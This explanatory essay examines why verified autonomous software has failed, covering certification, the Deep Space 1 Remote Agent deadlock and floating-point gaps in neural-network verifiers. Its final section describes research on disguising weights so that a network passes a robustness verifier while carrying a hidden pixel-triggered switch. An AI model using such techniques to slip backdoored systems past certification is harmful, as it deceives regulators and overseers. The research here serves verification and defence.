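# Why verified autonomous software has still failed in deployment

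## What a verification result says, and what else must be true

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, or exhaustive search by computer, to check that software or hardware meets its specification, a precise written statement of what it must and must not do. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that a proof can cover every input to a program at once, and that a failed attempt can turn up a counterexample, a concrete input on which the program goes wrong. Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon all use such methods. Builders of autonomous systems, meaning software that steers a spacecraft, an aircraft or a car without a person approving each action, have more reason than most to want them. Yet some of these systems have failed in use after proof, exhaustive search or years of certification work. Often the proof was correct, but what it proved was not enough to rule out the failure.

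Verification checks, by proof, search, analysis or testing, that a system meets its stated specification, while validation checks that the specification describes what people need from the system in use. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) illustrates the difference with a function called "inc", which should add one to a number but is specified only to take an integer and return an integer. If the programmer writes x − 1 by mistake, the code still meets its specification, so it is correct in the technical sense but useless.

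### Testing, analysis, search and proof

Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the specification. It can run the real code on the real processor, so it can catch compiler faults, which a proof about source code does not cover. But it covers only the runs that somebody tried. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug in DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, that got past extensive design reviews, code reviews and tests. According to *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xiang, Fulton and Chong, 2021), Kalra and colleagues concluded in 2016 that a self-driving fleet would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show by testing alone that it is reliable. Driving that far would take tens or hundreds of years.

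A static analyser examines a program's text without running it. Many analysers look for likely bugs and may miss some. A stricter kind, abstract interpretation, computes a range of values for each variable that includes every value it could take. If no value in these ranges causes a division by zero, no run of the program will divide by zero. Because the ranges can also include values that never occur, the analyser may raise false alarms. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, cite the analyser Astrée as a success, and note that its makers built it for a restricted class of software. Analysers of this sort are good at ruling out overflows and invalid memory accesses, but they mostly can't check whether the program computes the right thing.

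In model checking, an engineer writes a finite model of the system, and a tool automatically visits every reachable state looking for a violation of the specification. This suits programs in which several processes run at once, since the tool tries interleavings that no tester would think of. But each added process or variable multiplies the number of states, and past some size the search never finishes. Engineers therefore shrink the model, and the result no longer covers whatever they dropped.

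Deductive proof avoids visiting the states one by one. The engineer gives each function a contract, which consists of a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. The proof shows that whenever the inputs meet the precondition, the outputs meet the postcondition. In a machine-checked proof, a program such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle checks every step. Much of the work is finding an invariant, a condition that stays true at every step as the system runs. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) calls this the most important manual step in its proof about a moving robot. The proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down, and Moy and Ledinot concede that formal methods cannot find all the missing requirements.

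### Certification under DO-178C

Aircraft software enters service through a different process, certification, in which a regulator accepts evidence about a system. For airborne software, the usual guide to that evidence is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in December 2011. In its circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US regulator, the FAA, accepts DO-178C as a means of compliance but not the only one.

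A separate safety assessment first assigns the software a level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The level determines how much evidence the developer must provide. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, counts 66 objectives at Level A of the previous edition, DO-178B, and 65, 57 and 28 at Levels B, C and D. The objectives require plans, reviews, requirements traceable to code and tests, and, at Level A, tests that meet a demanding standard for covering the code's branches. People independent of the development team must do some of this work.

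None of it requires a mathematical proof, but a supplement, DO-333, allows formal verification to replace some of the tests. Airbus had won approval to do this before the supplement existed. Moy and Ledinot describe the procedure, which Airbus calls unit proof. An engineer writes a module's low-level requirements as preconditions and postconditions, writes the module in C, and runs a proof tool on both. Unit proof replaced some of the testing for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M. The higher-level requirements stayed in ordinary language, and Airbus checked the integrated software by testing.

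DO-178C is meant to ensure that software correctly implements its requirements, which is weaker than ensuring that it is safe. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed the standard's implicit argument and found that it draws a conclusion about safety from premises only about correctness. They consider this step justified in aviation because a separate process supplies requirements that are supposed to cover everything safety needs. If those requirements are bad, a developer can follow the guidance faithfully and implement them perfectly. Judging from incident reports, Rushby thought that essentially all flight software failures came from improper requirements and none from programming errors.

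Rushby also noticed a puzzle. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, yet the objectives concern correctness and contain no failure rates. How does more evidence of correctness buy a lower rate? One answer goes through the chance that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure, judged against what the requirements should have been. The chance of failure is then at most

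P(imperfect) × P(fails, if imperfect).

Rushby guessed from recorded incidents that the failure rate is around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse, and assumed that heavy system testing keeps the chance that imperfect software fails below 10⁻³. If so, Level A work may reduce the chance of imperfection only to about 10⁻⁴. The numbers are rough, but they show that certification gives grounds for confidence without proving the software perfect.

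### The form of a formal result

Every formal result has the form "under assumptions A, model M satisfies specification S", where A, M and S are all mathematical objects. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) repeats Avra Cohn's warning about verified computer chips, that verification relates a model of the chip to a model of the designers' intentions. The theorem does not include the chip or the intentions themselves.

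Xiang and colleagues use a small example from André Platzer in which a car drives straight at a fixed obstacle. The car is a distance d from the obstacle and moves at speed v. At least once every T seconds, a controller chooses between accelerating at rate a and braking at rate b. The specification is that d stays above zero.

Braking to a halt from speed v takes v²/2b metres, so the car can still stop as long as

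2bd > v².

This inequality is the invariant. While the car brakes, both sides shrink at the same rate, 2bv per second, so the inequality survives. Acceleration eats into the margin, and the controller may permit it only if the inequality will still hold one full cycle later. By then the car will have covered vT + aT²/2 metres and reached speed v + aT. Putting those values into the invariant and tidying up gives the test for acceleration:

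2bd > v² + (a + b)(aT² + 2vT).

If the car starts with 2bd > v² and accelerates only when the test passes, the invariant holds for ever, and d can never reach zero. KeYmaera X, a proof program for systems that mix software decisions with physics, can check the whole argument. The theorem reads

start condition → [(control; physics)*] d > 0,

where the square brackets mean "after every possible run" and the star means any number of cycles.

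With plausible values of v = 20 m/s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the car needs 33.3 metres to stop, and the controller may accelerate only when the obstacle is more than 36.0 metres away.

Each part of the formula stands in for something real, and the match can fail. M represents the running program, and usually only some of it. S represents what people need, and A represents the world. The word "satisfies" depends on tools and machinery that somebody has to trust. So five further conditions must hold before the theorem tells anyone about a deployed car:

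1. The code that matters was in the verified part.
2. The program behaves as the model does.
3. The specification captures what is needed.
4. The environment assumptions, the conditions on sensors, users and the physical world that the proof takes as given, hold in use.
5. The trusted base, meaning the tools, runtime, interfaces and hardware that the proof relies on without proving them correct, is sound.

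### Breaking the braking proof

Suppose the proof covers the routine that chooses between accelerating and braking, but a parking assistant from another supplier can also send commands to the brakes. If the assistant releases them 30 metres from the wall, the car crashes and the theorem is still true. The deadlock in the Remote Agent, control software that NASA flew on the Deep Space 1 spacecraft, arose in code outside the verified part. The boundary between verified and unverified code is easy to overlook, even in careful work. Other projects build on seL4, a small operating-system kernel, because it has a machine-checked proof, but according to its documentation, not every proved property is available on every platform and configuration. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a verified component running on a version of seL4 that is not the fully verified one, so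 its trust assumptions include unverified start-up code and device drivers.

Even without the parking assistant, the car can hit the wall if the program runs late. The model allows at most 0.1 seconds between decisions, but one busy cycle takes 0.2. The acceleration test passes when the car is 36.1 metres from the wall and moving at 20 m/s. By the time the brakes come on, the car is 32.1 metres from the wall and moving at 20.4 m/s. It needs 34.7 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 20 km/h.

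A program's arithmetic can also differ from the arithmetic in the model. Bernardi and colleagues show two nearly identical factorial programs, one in OCaml and one in Haskell. For the factorial of 30, the Haskell program returns the correct 33-digit number, but the OCaml program returns 458793068007522304 because its fixed-width integers overflow. A proof about ordinary mathematical integers therefore describes only the Haskell program.

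Real driving software makes the gap between program and model harder to close. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, studied the part of Autoware, an open-source driving platform, that keeps a vehicle on its planned path. Trigonometric functions in a faithful model made proof in KeYmaera X difficult, so Ishii proved safety for a simpler model in which steering and acceleration may take any value within set limits. Ishii then checked recorded simulator runs to see to what extent the real program stayed within those limits. In those runs the vehicle reached its targets to within roughly 0.2 to 0.4 metres in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. The proof covers every run of the simpler model, but the evidence for Autoware itself is limited to the recorded runs of a simple driving task on one map of Shinjuku.

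The specification d > 0 doesn't cover the lorry behind. A car that brakes at full force on a motorway for a harmless plastic bag satisfies it, and so does a car that stays parked. *Trusting Computations* (2012) gives the simpler example of a random-number generator whose specification asks only for a number from 0 to 1, produced without any input. A program that answers 0.5 every time provably meets that specification.

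The example makes strong assumptions about the environment, which are easy to miss because they look like ordinary physics. On a wet road, b might be 3 instead of 6, and stopping would then take 66.7 metres. The obstacle might also be moving. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* adds w(T + (v + aT)/b) to the safe distance for an obstacle with top speed w. If something approaches at 10 m/s, the safe distance rises from 36 metres to about 71. This formula still lets the obstacle set its speed directly. In a more realistic model, the obstacle would control its acceleration instead, and the safe distance would also have to include the obstacle's braking distance.

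The notation also hides the assumption that the speed sensor is accurate, because v stands for both the car's speed and the number the controller reads. Xiang and colleagues split v into a physical speed and a sensed speed, linked by an explicit equation, so that an analyst can delete the equation and see what no longer holds without it. If the sensor reads 15 m/s when the car is doing 20, the test permits acceleration until the wall is 21 metres away, which is too late to stop.

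A verification result also depends on the trusted base, the tools and hardware that are assumed to work correctly. KeYmaera X can use an outside program, Wolfram Engine, for arithmetic, and an error there could lead it to accept a false theorem. A compiler then has to translate the controller into machine code, and a processor has to run it. The CompCert compiler has a machine-checked proof that its output matches the source program, but Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) report in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that it has had bugs that could produce wrong code without warning. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) calls the trusted base the main threat to the validity of any formal result. The Pancake project has verified properties of a driver and has a verified compiler for it, but has not yet connected the two proofs in a single theorem.

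Engineers can shrink some of these gaps with more proof. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code that the kernel's proof assumes are correct, and says that further proofs could in principle remove these assumptions. On supported processors, checking the compiler's output has already removed the need to trust the compiler. But *What the Proofs Assume* also says that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain. *Igloo* (2020), on verified distributed systems, likewise accepts that some assumptions will remain, such as those about what an attacker can do. A proof also cannot show that people wanted the right thing. More proof helps least with the environment and the specification, and Rushby found that nearly all the failures in aviation came from the specification.

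The conditions overlap in some cases. A well-known proof of binary search treated integers as unbounded, and the program later failed when a sum overflowed. Computer Things says this can be called a wrong property or a broken assumption, and it would be as fair to call it a mismatch between program and model. In such a case, it is more useful to ask which repair would have prevented the failure than which label is correct.

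### Four labels for the cases

People arguing against formal methods cite some of the best-known software disasters, even though nobody had proved anything about the software involved. Each case below therefore has one of four labels.

- *Formally verified*: somebody proved, or exhaustively checked, a stated property of the software that failed.
- *Partly formally verified*: the proof or search covered only some components, an earlier version or an abstract model, and the rest had tests and reviews.
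- *Certified without known formal proof*: a regulator accepted the evidence, and no public record shows a formal proof.
- *Unverified*: there was neither formal verification nor certification. The developers may still have tested the software, and usually had.

The label describes the evidence that existed for the failed function before the failure. Airbus has proved some modules on the A380 correct, but a fault in another module would be labelled "certified without known formal proof".

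## Code outside the verified part: the Deep Space 1 Remote Agent

In May 1999 the Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, more than 100 million kilometres from Earth. About 20 hours later, the part of the software that issues commands stopped because two of its tasks were each waiting for the other. Two years earlier, researchers using model checking had found the same mistake in a neighbouring part of the program. So the first of the five conditions, that the verified part includes the code that matters, did not hold.

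### The planner, the Executive and Livingstone

Deep Space 1 launched on 24 October 1998 to test twelve new technologies for later missions. Operators normally control a probe by sending it detailed, timed commands. NASA's Ames Research Center and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) designed the Remote Agent to take goals instead and work out the commands on board. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists the only two goals for the flight: an hour of navigation work every day, and at most 12 hours of thrust from the ion engine.

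The planner turned these goals into a schedule and added the steps they required, such as a turn to point the camera at an asteroid before photographing it. Each plan had 15 to 25 activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to compute. A second component, the Executive, broke the activities into commands, sent them and checked that they had worked. The third, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft's parts to diagnose failures. In an example from JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, the camera stops responding. The Executive queries Livingstone and switches the camera off and on again. If that doesn't help, it requests a new plan from the planner. All three components used models that engineers had written by hand. The Remote Agent could not learn, its JPL manager, Doug Bernard, told the trade journalist McHale.

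The Executive ran many tasks at once. Its lowest layer, the core services, started and stopped tasks and kept them from undoing each other's work. Other modules, including one that ran the plans, sat above the core services, and the programs specific to this mission sat above those modules. The programmers wrote all of it in Lisp, using ESL, a special-purpose language that JPL had built on top of Lisp.

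### The 1997 search with SPIN

In April and May 1997, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues applied a model checker called SPIN to the core services, concentrating on the lock table (*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*). A task that needs a condition to hold, such as the camera being on, first locks that condition in the table so that no other task can turn the camera off. A database records which conditions hold on the spacecraft. A background process, the daemon, compares the table with the database, and if a locked condition no longer holds, it interrupts the tasks that depend on it.

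SPIN cannot read Lisp, so the group rewrote the code by hand in SPIN's language, Promela. They kept the operations on the lock table, dropped almost everything else, and allowed only a few tasks and conditions. About 3,000 lines of Lisp became 500 lines of Promela. The rewrite took 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks, and the checking took about one week more. In each search, SPIN typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states in 0.5 to 20 seconds, using at most 7 megabytes of memory.

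The group checked two properties. The release property required every task to release all its locks before it ended. The abort property required that if a locked condition broke, every task relying on it would end. In temporal logic, the abort property reads

□(property broken → ◇ tasks informed),

where □ means "at every moment" and ◇ means "then or at some later moment".

The search revealed five errors. One broke the release property, three broke the abort property, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. In the release error, the daemon could interrupt a task just as the task was releasing a lock, and the task would end with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected all the code except the release itself against such interruptions.

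Havelund and colleagues used their judgement to decide what to leave out of the model, and did not prove that it kept every error in the Lisp program. Finding no errors with SPIN would therefore have been only weak evidence that the Lisp had none. An error report is easier to trust because it can be checked against the original code, and every error found in the model was also a real error in the Lisp. The programmers said they would probably not have found these errors otherwise.

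### How the daemon missed an event

One of the abort errors was in how the daemon went to sleep. The daemon sleeps when it has nothing to do, and a change to the lock table or the database sends an event that wakes it. An event that arrives while the daemon is still busy might get lost, because the daemon is not yet waiting for it. To prevent this, the programmers gave each event a counter that goes up by one every time it occurs. Before going to sleep, the daemon compares the counters' total with the total it last recorded. If the total has changed, it checks the table again.

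This almost works. SPIN produced a trace in which it does not:

1. The daemon checks the lock table and finds nothing wrong.
2. It compares the counters and finds no change, so its next instruction is to sleep.
3. Before it carries out that instruction, a locked condition breaks. The counter goes up, but the daemon is not asleep yet, so the event has nobody to wake.
4. The daemon goes to sleep, and the broken condition goes unnoticed.

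The group suggested putting the comparison and the sleep in a single critical section, a stretch of code that the scheduler may not interrupt. An event would then come either before the comparison, which would detect it, or after the daemon was asleep, and would wake it.

### 300 hours of testing

NASA qualified the Remote Agent for flight mainly by testing. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues) describes how the team started from the planned flight scenario and varied the goals, the faults and their timing. The most realistic test equipment ran no faster than real time, and other teams needed it too. The Remote Agent team managed ten tests in four weeks on one such rig, so it ran most tests on cheaper simulators. Over 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed did not trigger the deadlock. Nicola Muscettola of Ames, quoted in JPL's *Remote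 Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), put the number of ground runs at about 3,000.

A tester can choose the goals and the faults, but usually not the order in which the scheduler switches between tasks, and there are too many orders to try them all. Penix calculates in *Practical Model Checking* that two processes of ten steps each can interleave in about 10⁵ ways, and two processes of 100 steps each in about 10⁵⁹. Ordinary test runs may also keep repeating a few of these orders. If every run had the same independent chance of deadlock, a chance much above one in a thousand would be implausible after 3,000 clean runs. The failure on the first flight therefore suggests that the timing in space was different, and Havelund and colleagues say that nobody had anticipated the flight conditions during testing.

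Bernard and colleagues write that they chose tests to exercise the models of the spacecraft and expected these to test the underlying engines, including the Executive, as a side effect. They thought this was reasonable for code that had run unchanged for years, but some of the Executive's code was new.

### The flight

The team had planned a 12-hour trial without on-board planning, to build confidence. On 6 May an unrelated fault put the spacecraft into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. With one week left for the experiment, the mission's managers skipped the trial and went straight to the two-day scenario.

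A signal confirming that the Remote Agent was in control reached Earth at 11:04 am Pacific time on 17 May. The planner's search soon took a different path from the one in ground tests, which worried the team. The plan was correct, but the search had differed because the onboard list of target asteroids did not match the copy on the ground. The operators had also arranged a simulated fault in which the camera would not switch off. *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (Rayman, 1999) describes how the Remote Agent tried several times to switch it off, then made a new plan that allowed for the extra power. The Remote Agent took its pictures, turned the spacecraft and started the ion engine.

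At about 7 am on Tuesday, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had not sent the command to stop the engine. The spacecraft and most of the Remote Agent were healthy, but the Executive had stopped running the plan.

The fault lay in the plan-running code, where two tasks took turns. Task A waited for event 1 and then signalled event 2. Task B did the reverse. Stripped of its Lisp, A's loop was roughly this:

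```
repeat forever:
    if my count = counter of event 1:
        wait for event 1
    my count := counter of event 1
    signal event 2
```

As in the daemon, the scheduler could switch tasks between the comparison and the wait. Suppose A has just signalled event 2 and gone back to the top of its loop, and the counter of event 1 is 5.

| Step | Task A | Task B | Counter of event 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
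| 1 | Compares its count, 5, with the counter and finds no new event | | 5 |
| 2 | | Responds to event 2 and signals event 1, but nobody is waiting for it | 6 |
| 3 | | Finds no new event 2 and waits for one | 6 |
| 4 | Waits for event 1 | | 6 |

Now A will not signal event 2 until event 1 occurs again, and B will not signal event 1 until event 2 occurs again, so both wait forever. The daemon's version of the mistake was milder because any later change on the spacecraft would have woken it, whereas each of these tasks could get its next event only from the other.

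### Shutting it down and flying again

The deadlock did not endanger the spacecraft, because a single command could disable the Remote Agent. All the agent's messages to the flight software passed through a small manager program within the flight software. On that command, the manager would cut off communication and then stop the Lisp process. Either ground operators or the spacecraft's own fault protection could issue the command. This safeguard was simpler than a runtime monitor that checks a proof's assumptions, but it limited the damage from any fault that left the flight software working.

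The Remote Agent could still have done harm before anybody stopped it, by using up memory, processor time or radio capacity, or by sending bad commands. Nayak and colleagues tested the resource problem by having the agent run a script written to use up those resources. To guard against bad commands, engineers reviewed the commands from the planned scenarios, and software checked them against the flight rules.

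Because the spacecraft was safe, the operators could leave the Remote Agent running for hours and collect diagnostic data from it. They stopped the experiment at 4:10 pm, according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999). Rayman explains that a back-up command, which the Remote Agent had issued when it started the engine, shut the engine down. By then the experiment had met about 70% of its objectives.

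By late Tuesday afternoon the team had found the missing critical section, and they soon wrote a patch. They also designed a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives and tested it with the patch overnight. On Wednesday the mission's managers accepted the new scenario but refused to send the patch because it had not been tested enough. The old code had failed once after thousands of clean runs, and the team thought another deadlock was very unlikely within six hours. They prepared a procedure for meeting most of the objectives even if one occurred.

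The second run, on Friday 21 May, met all the remaining objectives despite another fault. A message confirming a change in the ion engine's state never reached the Remote Agent, which then correctly stopped preparing the engine to fire. The team had known that lost messages could mislead the program. Resending the values at regular intervals would have avoided the problem, but the team had considered that outside the scope of the experiment.

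### A weekend with Java PathFinder

That same Friday, the Remote Agent team gave the Ames verification group the Executive's source code and challenged them to see how long formal methods would take to find the error. The group knew the failure involved an exchange of signals between a planner process and an Executive process, but not where the error was. They gave themselves until Monday, when the Remote Agent team would be back from mission control.

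One team read through the code and picked out about 700 questionable lines. On Saturday afternoon it passed these to a second team without saying what it suspected. The second team spent most of its time understanding the code, and by Sunday morning it had written a small model in Java. Java PathFinder, a tool Ames had developed after the 1997 study, automatically translated the model into Promela. SPIN then searched the translation and found the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

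Members of both teams did much of the work of finding the error. They recognised the pattern from 1997, so they knew which few operations the model had to include. Cutting the code down took about two hours, compared with weeks in the first study. SPIN then confirmed that the suspected error could cause a deadlock. The group still had to translate the flight code from Lisp into Java by hand.

The counters were also a problem because they can grow without limit, and a model checker needs a finite number of states. The group made the counter run 0, 1, 2 and then return to 0. This could in principle produce a false alarm, because after exactly three events the counter looks as if nothing has happened. A later tool replaced the counters with true-or-false facts, such as whether a task's count equals the event's counter, and automatically proved the replacement sound.

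Other work relied less on suspecting the bug in advance. *JAVA Model Checking* describes a check that runs the program once and looks for shared data that tasks access without protection. The check flagged the event counter in a Java version of the faulty code. Guided by this warning, and with the counters abstracted, Java PathFinder found the deadlock within 15 seconds.

### How the story became one about a failed proof

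Ron Garret, who designed the Executive's language, remembers the case differently. He told Bell in *LISP in Space* that the team had a formal proof that programs written in the language could not deadlock. The proof assumed that programmers would use only the language's own constructs, but one programmer called lower-level Lisp instead.

Havelund and colleagues searched a hand-made model of one part of the Executive, which is much weaker than proving something about the whole Executive. Neither of the two properties they stated was a general absence of deadlock. The work was a feasibility study to evaluate the technology, and it could not have covered the faulty code because the programmers wrote that code after the study had ended. The core services had been partly formally verified, but the code that failed in flight had only been tested.

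Garret may still be right about how the mistake happened. The published excerpt refers to the counter as `esl::event-count`, and in Common Lisp a double colon gives access to a name that a package has not made public. A programmer working around the language might well write that, although Havelund and colleagues had anonymised the excerpt. If the team relied on a rule that everyone stay inside the language, nothing seems to have enforced it.

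Later accounts get other details wrong. The team stopped the experiment and flew a new scenario with the bug still in place. But Garret recalls freeing the stuck program by sending it an event and letting the scenario continue, and *Very Remote Debugging* describes the team fixing the running code in space.

The reported distance from Earth also varies. Garret puts the spacecraft 150 million miles away, with a round-trip signal delay of an hour. *Model Checking Programs*, by Visser, Havelund and colleagues, puts it 60,000 miles away, a quarter of the distance to the Moon. That figure is probably missing three zeros, since NASA gives more than 60,000,000 miles, or about 96 million kilometres. Rayman's log for 19 May is more precise, giving 122 million kilometres and a round-trip signal time of a little over 13.5 minutes.

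### Why nobody looked for the same mistake elsewhere

Havelund and colleagues say they did not extend the first study to the rest of the Executive because they had neither the assignment nor the resources to verify all of it, and because the faulty code did not exist yet. These reasons explain the limits of the work in 1997, but somebody could have returned to verify more of the Executive in the following two years.

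The labor required was one obstacle to verifying more of the code. Penix estimates that the Remote Agent study covered about 30 lines of code per person per day. At that rate, another 3,000 lines would have taken one person 100 working days. For comparison, Bernard and colleagues put the main testing campaign at four half-time engineers for six months, or about one person-year.

But looking for a known mistake does not require a model checker. Somebody could have listed every place where the Executive waits for an event and checked whether a critical section enclosed the test before it. The readers at Ames found the suspicious code within about a day, partly because they remembered the earlier error. The developer of ESL also knew about the earlier errors, since Havelund and colleagues thank him for responding to their reports. But Garret told Bell that he had handed the coding to a new colleague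 with very little instruction, so the person who wrote the faulty code may never have heard of the 1997 error. With a coding rule, or an automatic check on each new version, that programmer would have learned of the mistake without having to know about the report on the old code.

Even if the team had found the error late in the project, it might not have been able to prevent the failure. From January 1999, a board had to approve each change to the Remote Agent, because every repair meant more testing. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. The team could often plan the flight to avoid a known bug, but that is hard when the bug depends on the order in which tasks happen to run.

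### What the case says about model checking

The 1997 study is good evidence that model checking finds errors that testing misses. Once the model existed, SPIN exposed the missed-event pattern in seconds, whereas hundreds of hours of testing never triggered another instance of the same pattern. Bernard and colleagues concluded that future teams should use formal methods, particularly on the engines. Engines stay the same from one mission to the next, so several missions can share the cost.

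Visser and colleagues also conclude that researchers should check programs as well as designs. A missing critical section is a coding error, and a design would usually not be detailed enough to show it. They rebuilt Java PathFinder so that it ran compiled Java directly, without translating it for SPIN. According to Penix's figures, the amount of code one person could analyse in a day rose from 30 lines in 1997 to 1,000 in 2002.

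It is harder to say whether model checking would have prevented the failure, because the group in the weekend exercise knew that there was a bug, knew roughly what kind of exchange it involved, and had seen one like it before. An engineer checking the whole Executive before launch would not have known the first two things. Penix also cautions that the group's successes were "about error detection, not full verification", and that on most real programs the model checker would run out of memory. A more basic limitation was that Java PathFinder checked Java programs, while NASA still wrote its control software in C and C++.

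Even a complete search of the Executive would have covered only its behavior under the outside conditions included in the model. In Friday's run, a message was lost somewhere between the flight software and the manager program. The search would have missed that fault if the model assumed that every message arrives.

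## When the running controller differs from the model that was verified

A theorem can be true of a model but false of the program if the model leaves out something the program does, as the hand-made model of the Remote Agent's code did. Nothing in the proof will reveal the omission. The most precise examples involve neural networks, where researchers have traced the mismatch to the last digit of a sum. They demonstrated this in laboratories, not in deployed systems.

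### What a robustness proof states

An image classifier gives every possible label a score and picks the label with the highest one. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice can change the winner. A robustness proof rules this out in the neighbourhood of one picture. Let x₀ be a handwritten 7 whose pixels have brightness values between 0 and 1, and let m(x) be the score for "7" minus the highest other score. The theorem reads

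m(x) > 0 for every picture x in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than ε.

If ε is 0.1, the theorem covers far more pictures than anyone could test. MIPVerify, a widely studied verifier, turns the network into linear constraints, with yes-or-no variables for the units that switch on and off. A general optimisation program, the solver, then searches for the smallest m(x) in the permitted range. If that minimum is above zero, MIPVerify reports that the network is robust at x₀. Such verifiers are called complete because, given enough time, they either prove the property or find a counterexample.

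In the mathematics, every score is a real number, but computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest.

### How rounding can flip a decision

Suppose a small network tells a car to brake when three signals add up to more than 0.6, and the signals are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In exact arithmetic the sum is 0.6, so the car does not brake. In double precision, which keeps about 16 decimal digits, adding from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, and the car brakes. Adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6, and the car does not brake.

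That flip happens only when the score is almost exactly on the threshold. Large numbers that cancel can cause a flip however far the true score is from the threshold. For example, if the signals are 10¹⁶, 1 and −10¹⁶ and the threshold is 0.5, the true sum is 1, which is above the threshold. But 10¹⁶ + 1 has 17 digits and rounds back to 10¹⁶, so adding from left to right gives 0, which is below it. Adding the two large numbers first gives 1.

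This can happen even when the compiler and processor work correctly. Each addition follows the floating-point standard, but the standard doesn't specify the order in which a program should add up a list of numbers. Software libraries use whatever order is fastest on the chip.

### Pictures that the verifier had ruled out

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for pictures close enough to the threshold for ordinary rounding to matter. They trained one network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For each picture, the search had three steps:

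1. Darken the picture gradually until MIPVerify's verdict is about to change from "robust" to "not robust". The two brightness factors on either side of the change differ by less than 10⁻⁷.
2. On the side where the verdict is still "robust", use MIPVerify to find the permitted picture with the smallest margin m.
3. Change patches of that picture at random by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, and keep the changes that lower the margin computed by the real program.

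If the margin falls below zero, the program makes a misclassification that the verifier had ruled out. The search starts from a picture whose smallest margin is close to zero, and better training cannot eliminate such pictures. Some picture has a smallest margin as close to zero as one likes whenever the network's scores vary continuously and the network is robust somewhere for a label but does not give every picture that label.

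Jia and Rinard tried 32 pictures from each collection on five ways of computing the network's convolutions, its main image-processing step. All five came with PyTorch, a standard library. The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases.

| How the program computed convolutions | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
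| Graphics chip, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics chip, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics chip, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The weights in each column are the same, so the differences come only from the arithmetic. The Winograd method is faster but rounds less accurately, and it failed most often. In 18 of the cases the third step was unnecessary because the picture from the second step already fooled the program.

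The search targeted the edge of the verified region, so its 82 successes don't measure how often verification fails on ordinary photographs. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, uses cautious approximations that help protect against such errors, though it sometimes gives no answer. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST pictures and for none of the darkened ones, so this search could not have found a false proof. Jia and Rinard could still get a wrong result from CROWN, but only with a network they designed themselves.

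### Networks designed to pass the check

Someone who supplies the network can also exploit large numbers that cancel. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a small network with a unit whose largest value is ω − ω + 1, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. The running program adds the 1 last and gets the right answer. The solver inside MIPVerify rearranges the sum in ways its user can't control, and the 1 is lost to rounding. The verifier therefore computes that the unit always outputs 0 and that every input gets the same label, but the running network gives some inputs the other label.

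The group tried 500 values for another weight with each of 17 values for ω, and ran MIPVerify with three different solvers. MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time. Anyone inspecting the network would find a weight of 2⁵⁴ suspicious, so the group replaced it with ordinary-looking weights, spread over 20 or 50 layers, that multiply to the same value. The disguised networks passed verification every time for all but the smallest ω, where between 92% and 99% passed with all three solvers.

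Such a unit can act as a switch. Zombori and colleagues attached one to a digit classifier so that it responded when the top left pixel was brighter than 0.05. That pixel is black in every MNIST picture, so ordinary tests would not reveal the switch. The enlarged network got the same verification results as the original, but anyone who brightened that pixel could trigger behaviour the attacker had chosen. The group had in mind a future in which an authority uses a verifier to certify AI systems and a dishonest developer wants an unsafe one approved.

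Their defence against this attack is to add a very small random change to the weights, which presumably stops the large numbers from cancelling exactly. They expected other numerical attacks to get around the defence.

### Verifying the network that will run

More accurate arithmetic in the verifier would not solve the problem. Suppose the deployed program adds 10¹⁶, 1 and −10¹⁶ from left to right. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic correctly proves that the sum is 1, but the program rounds and computes 0. Zombori and colleagues point out that research on verification has almost always analyzed the network in exact arithmetic, although people run it with rounding.

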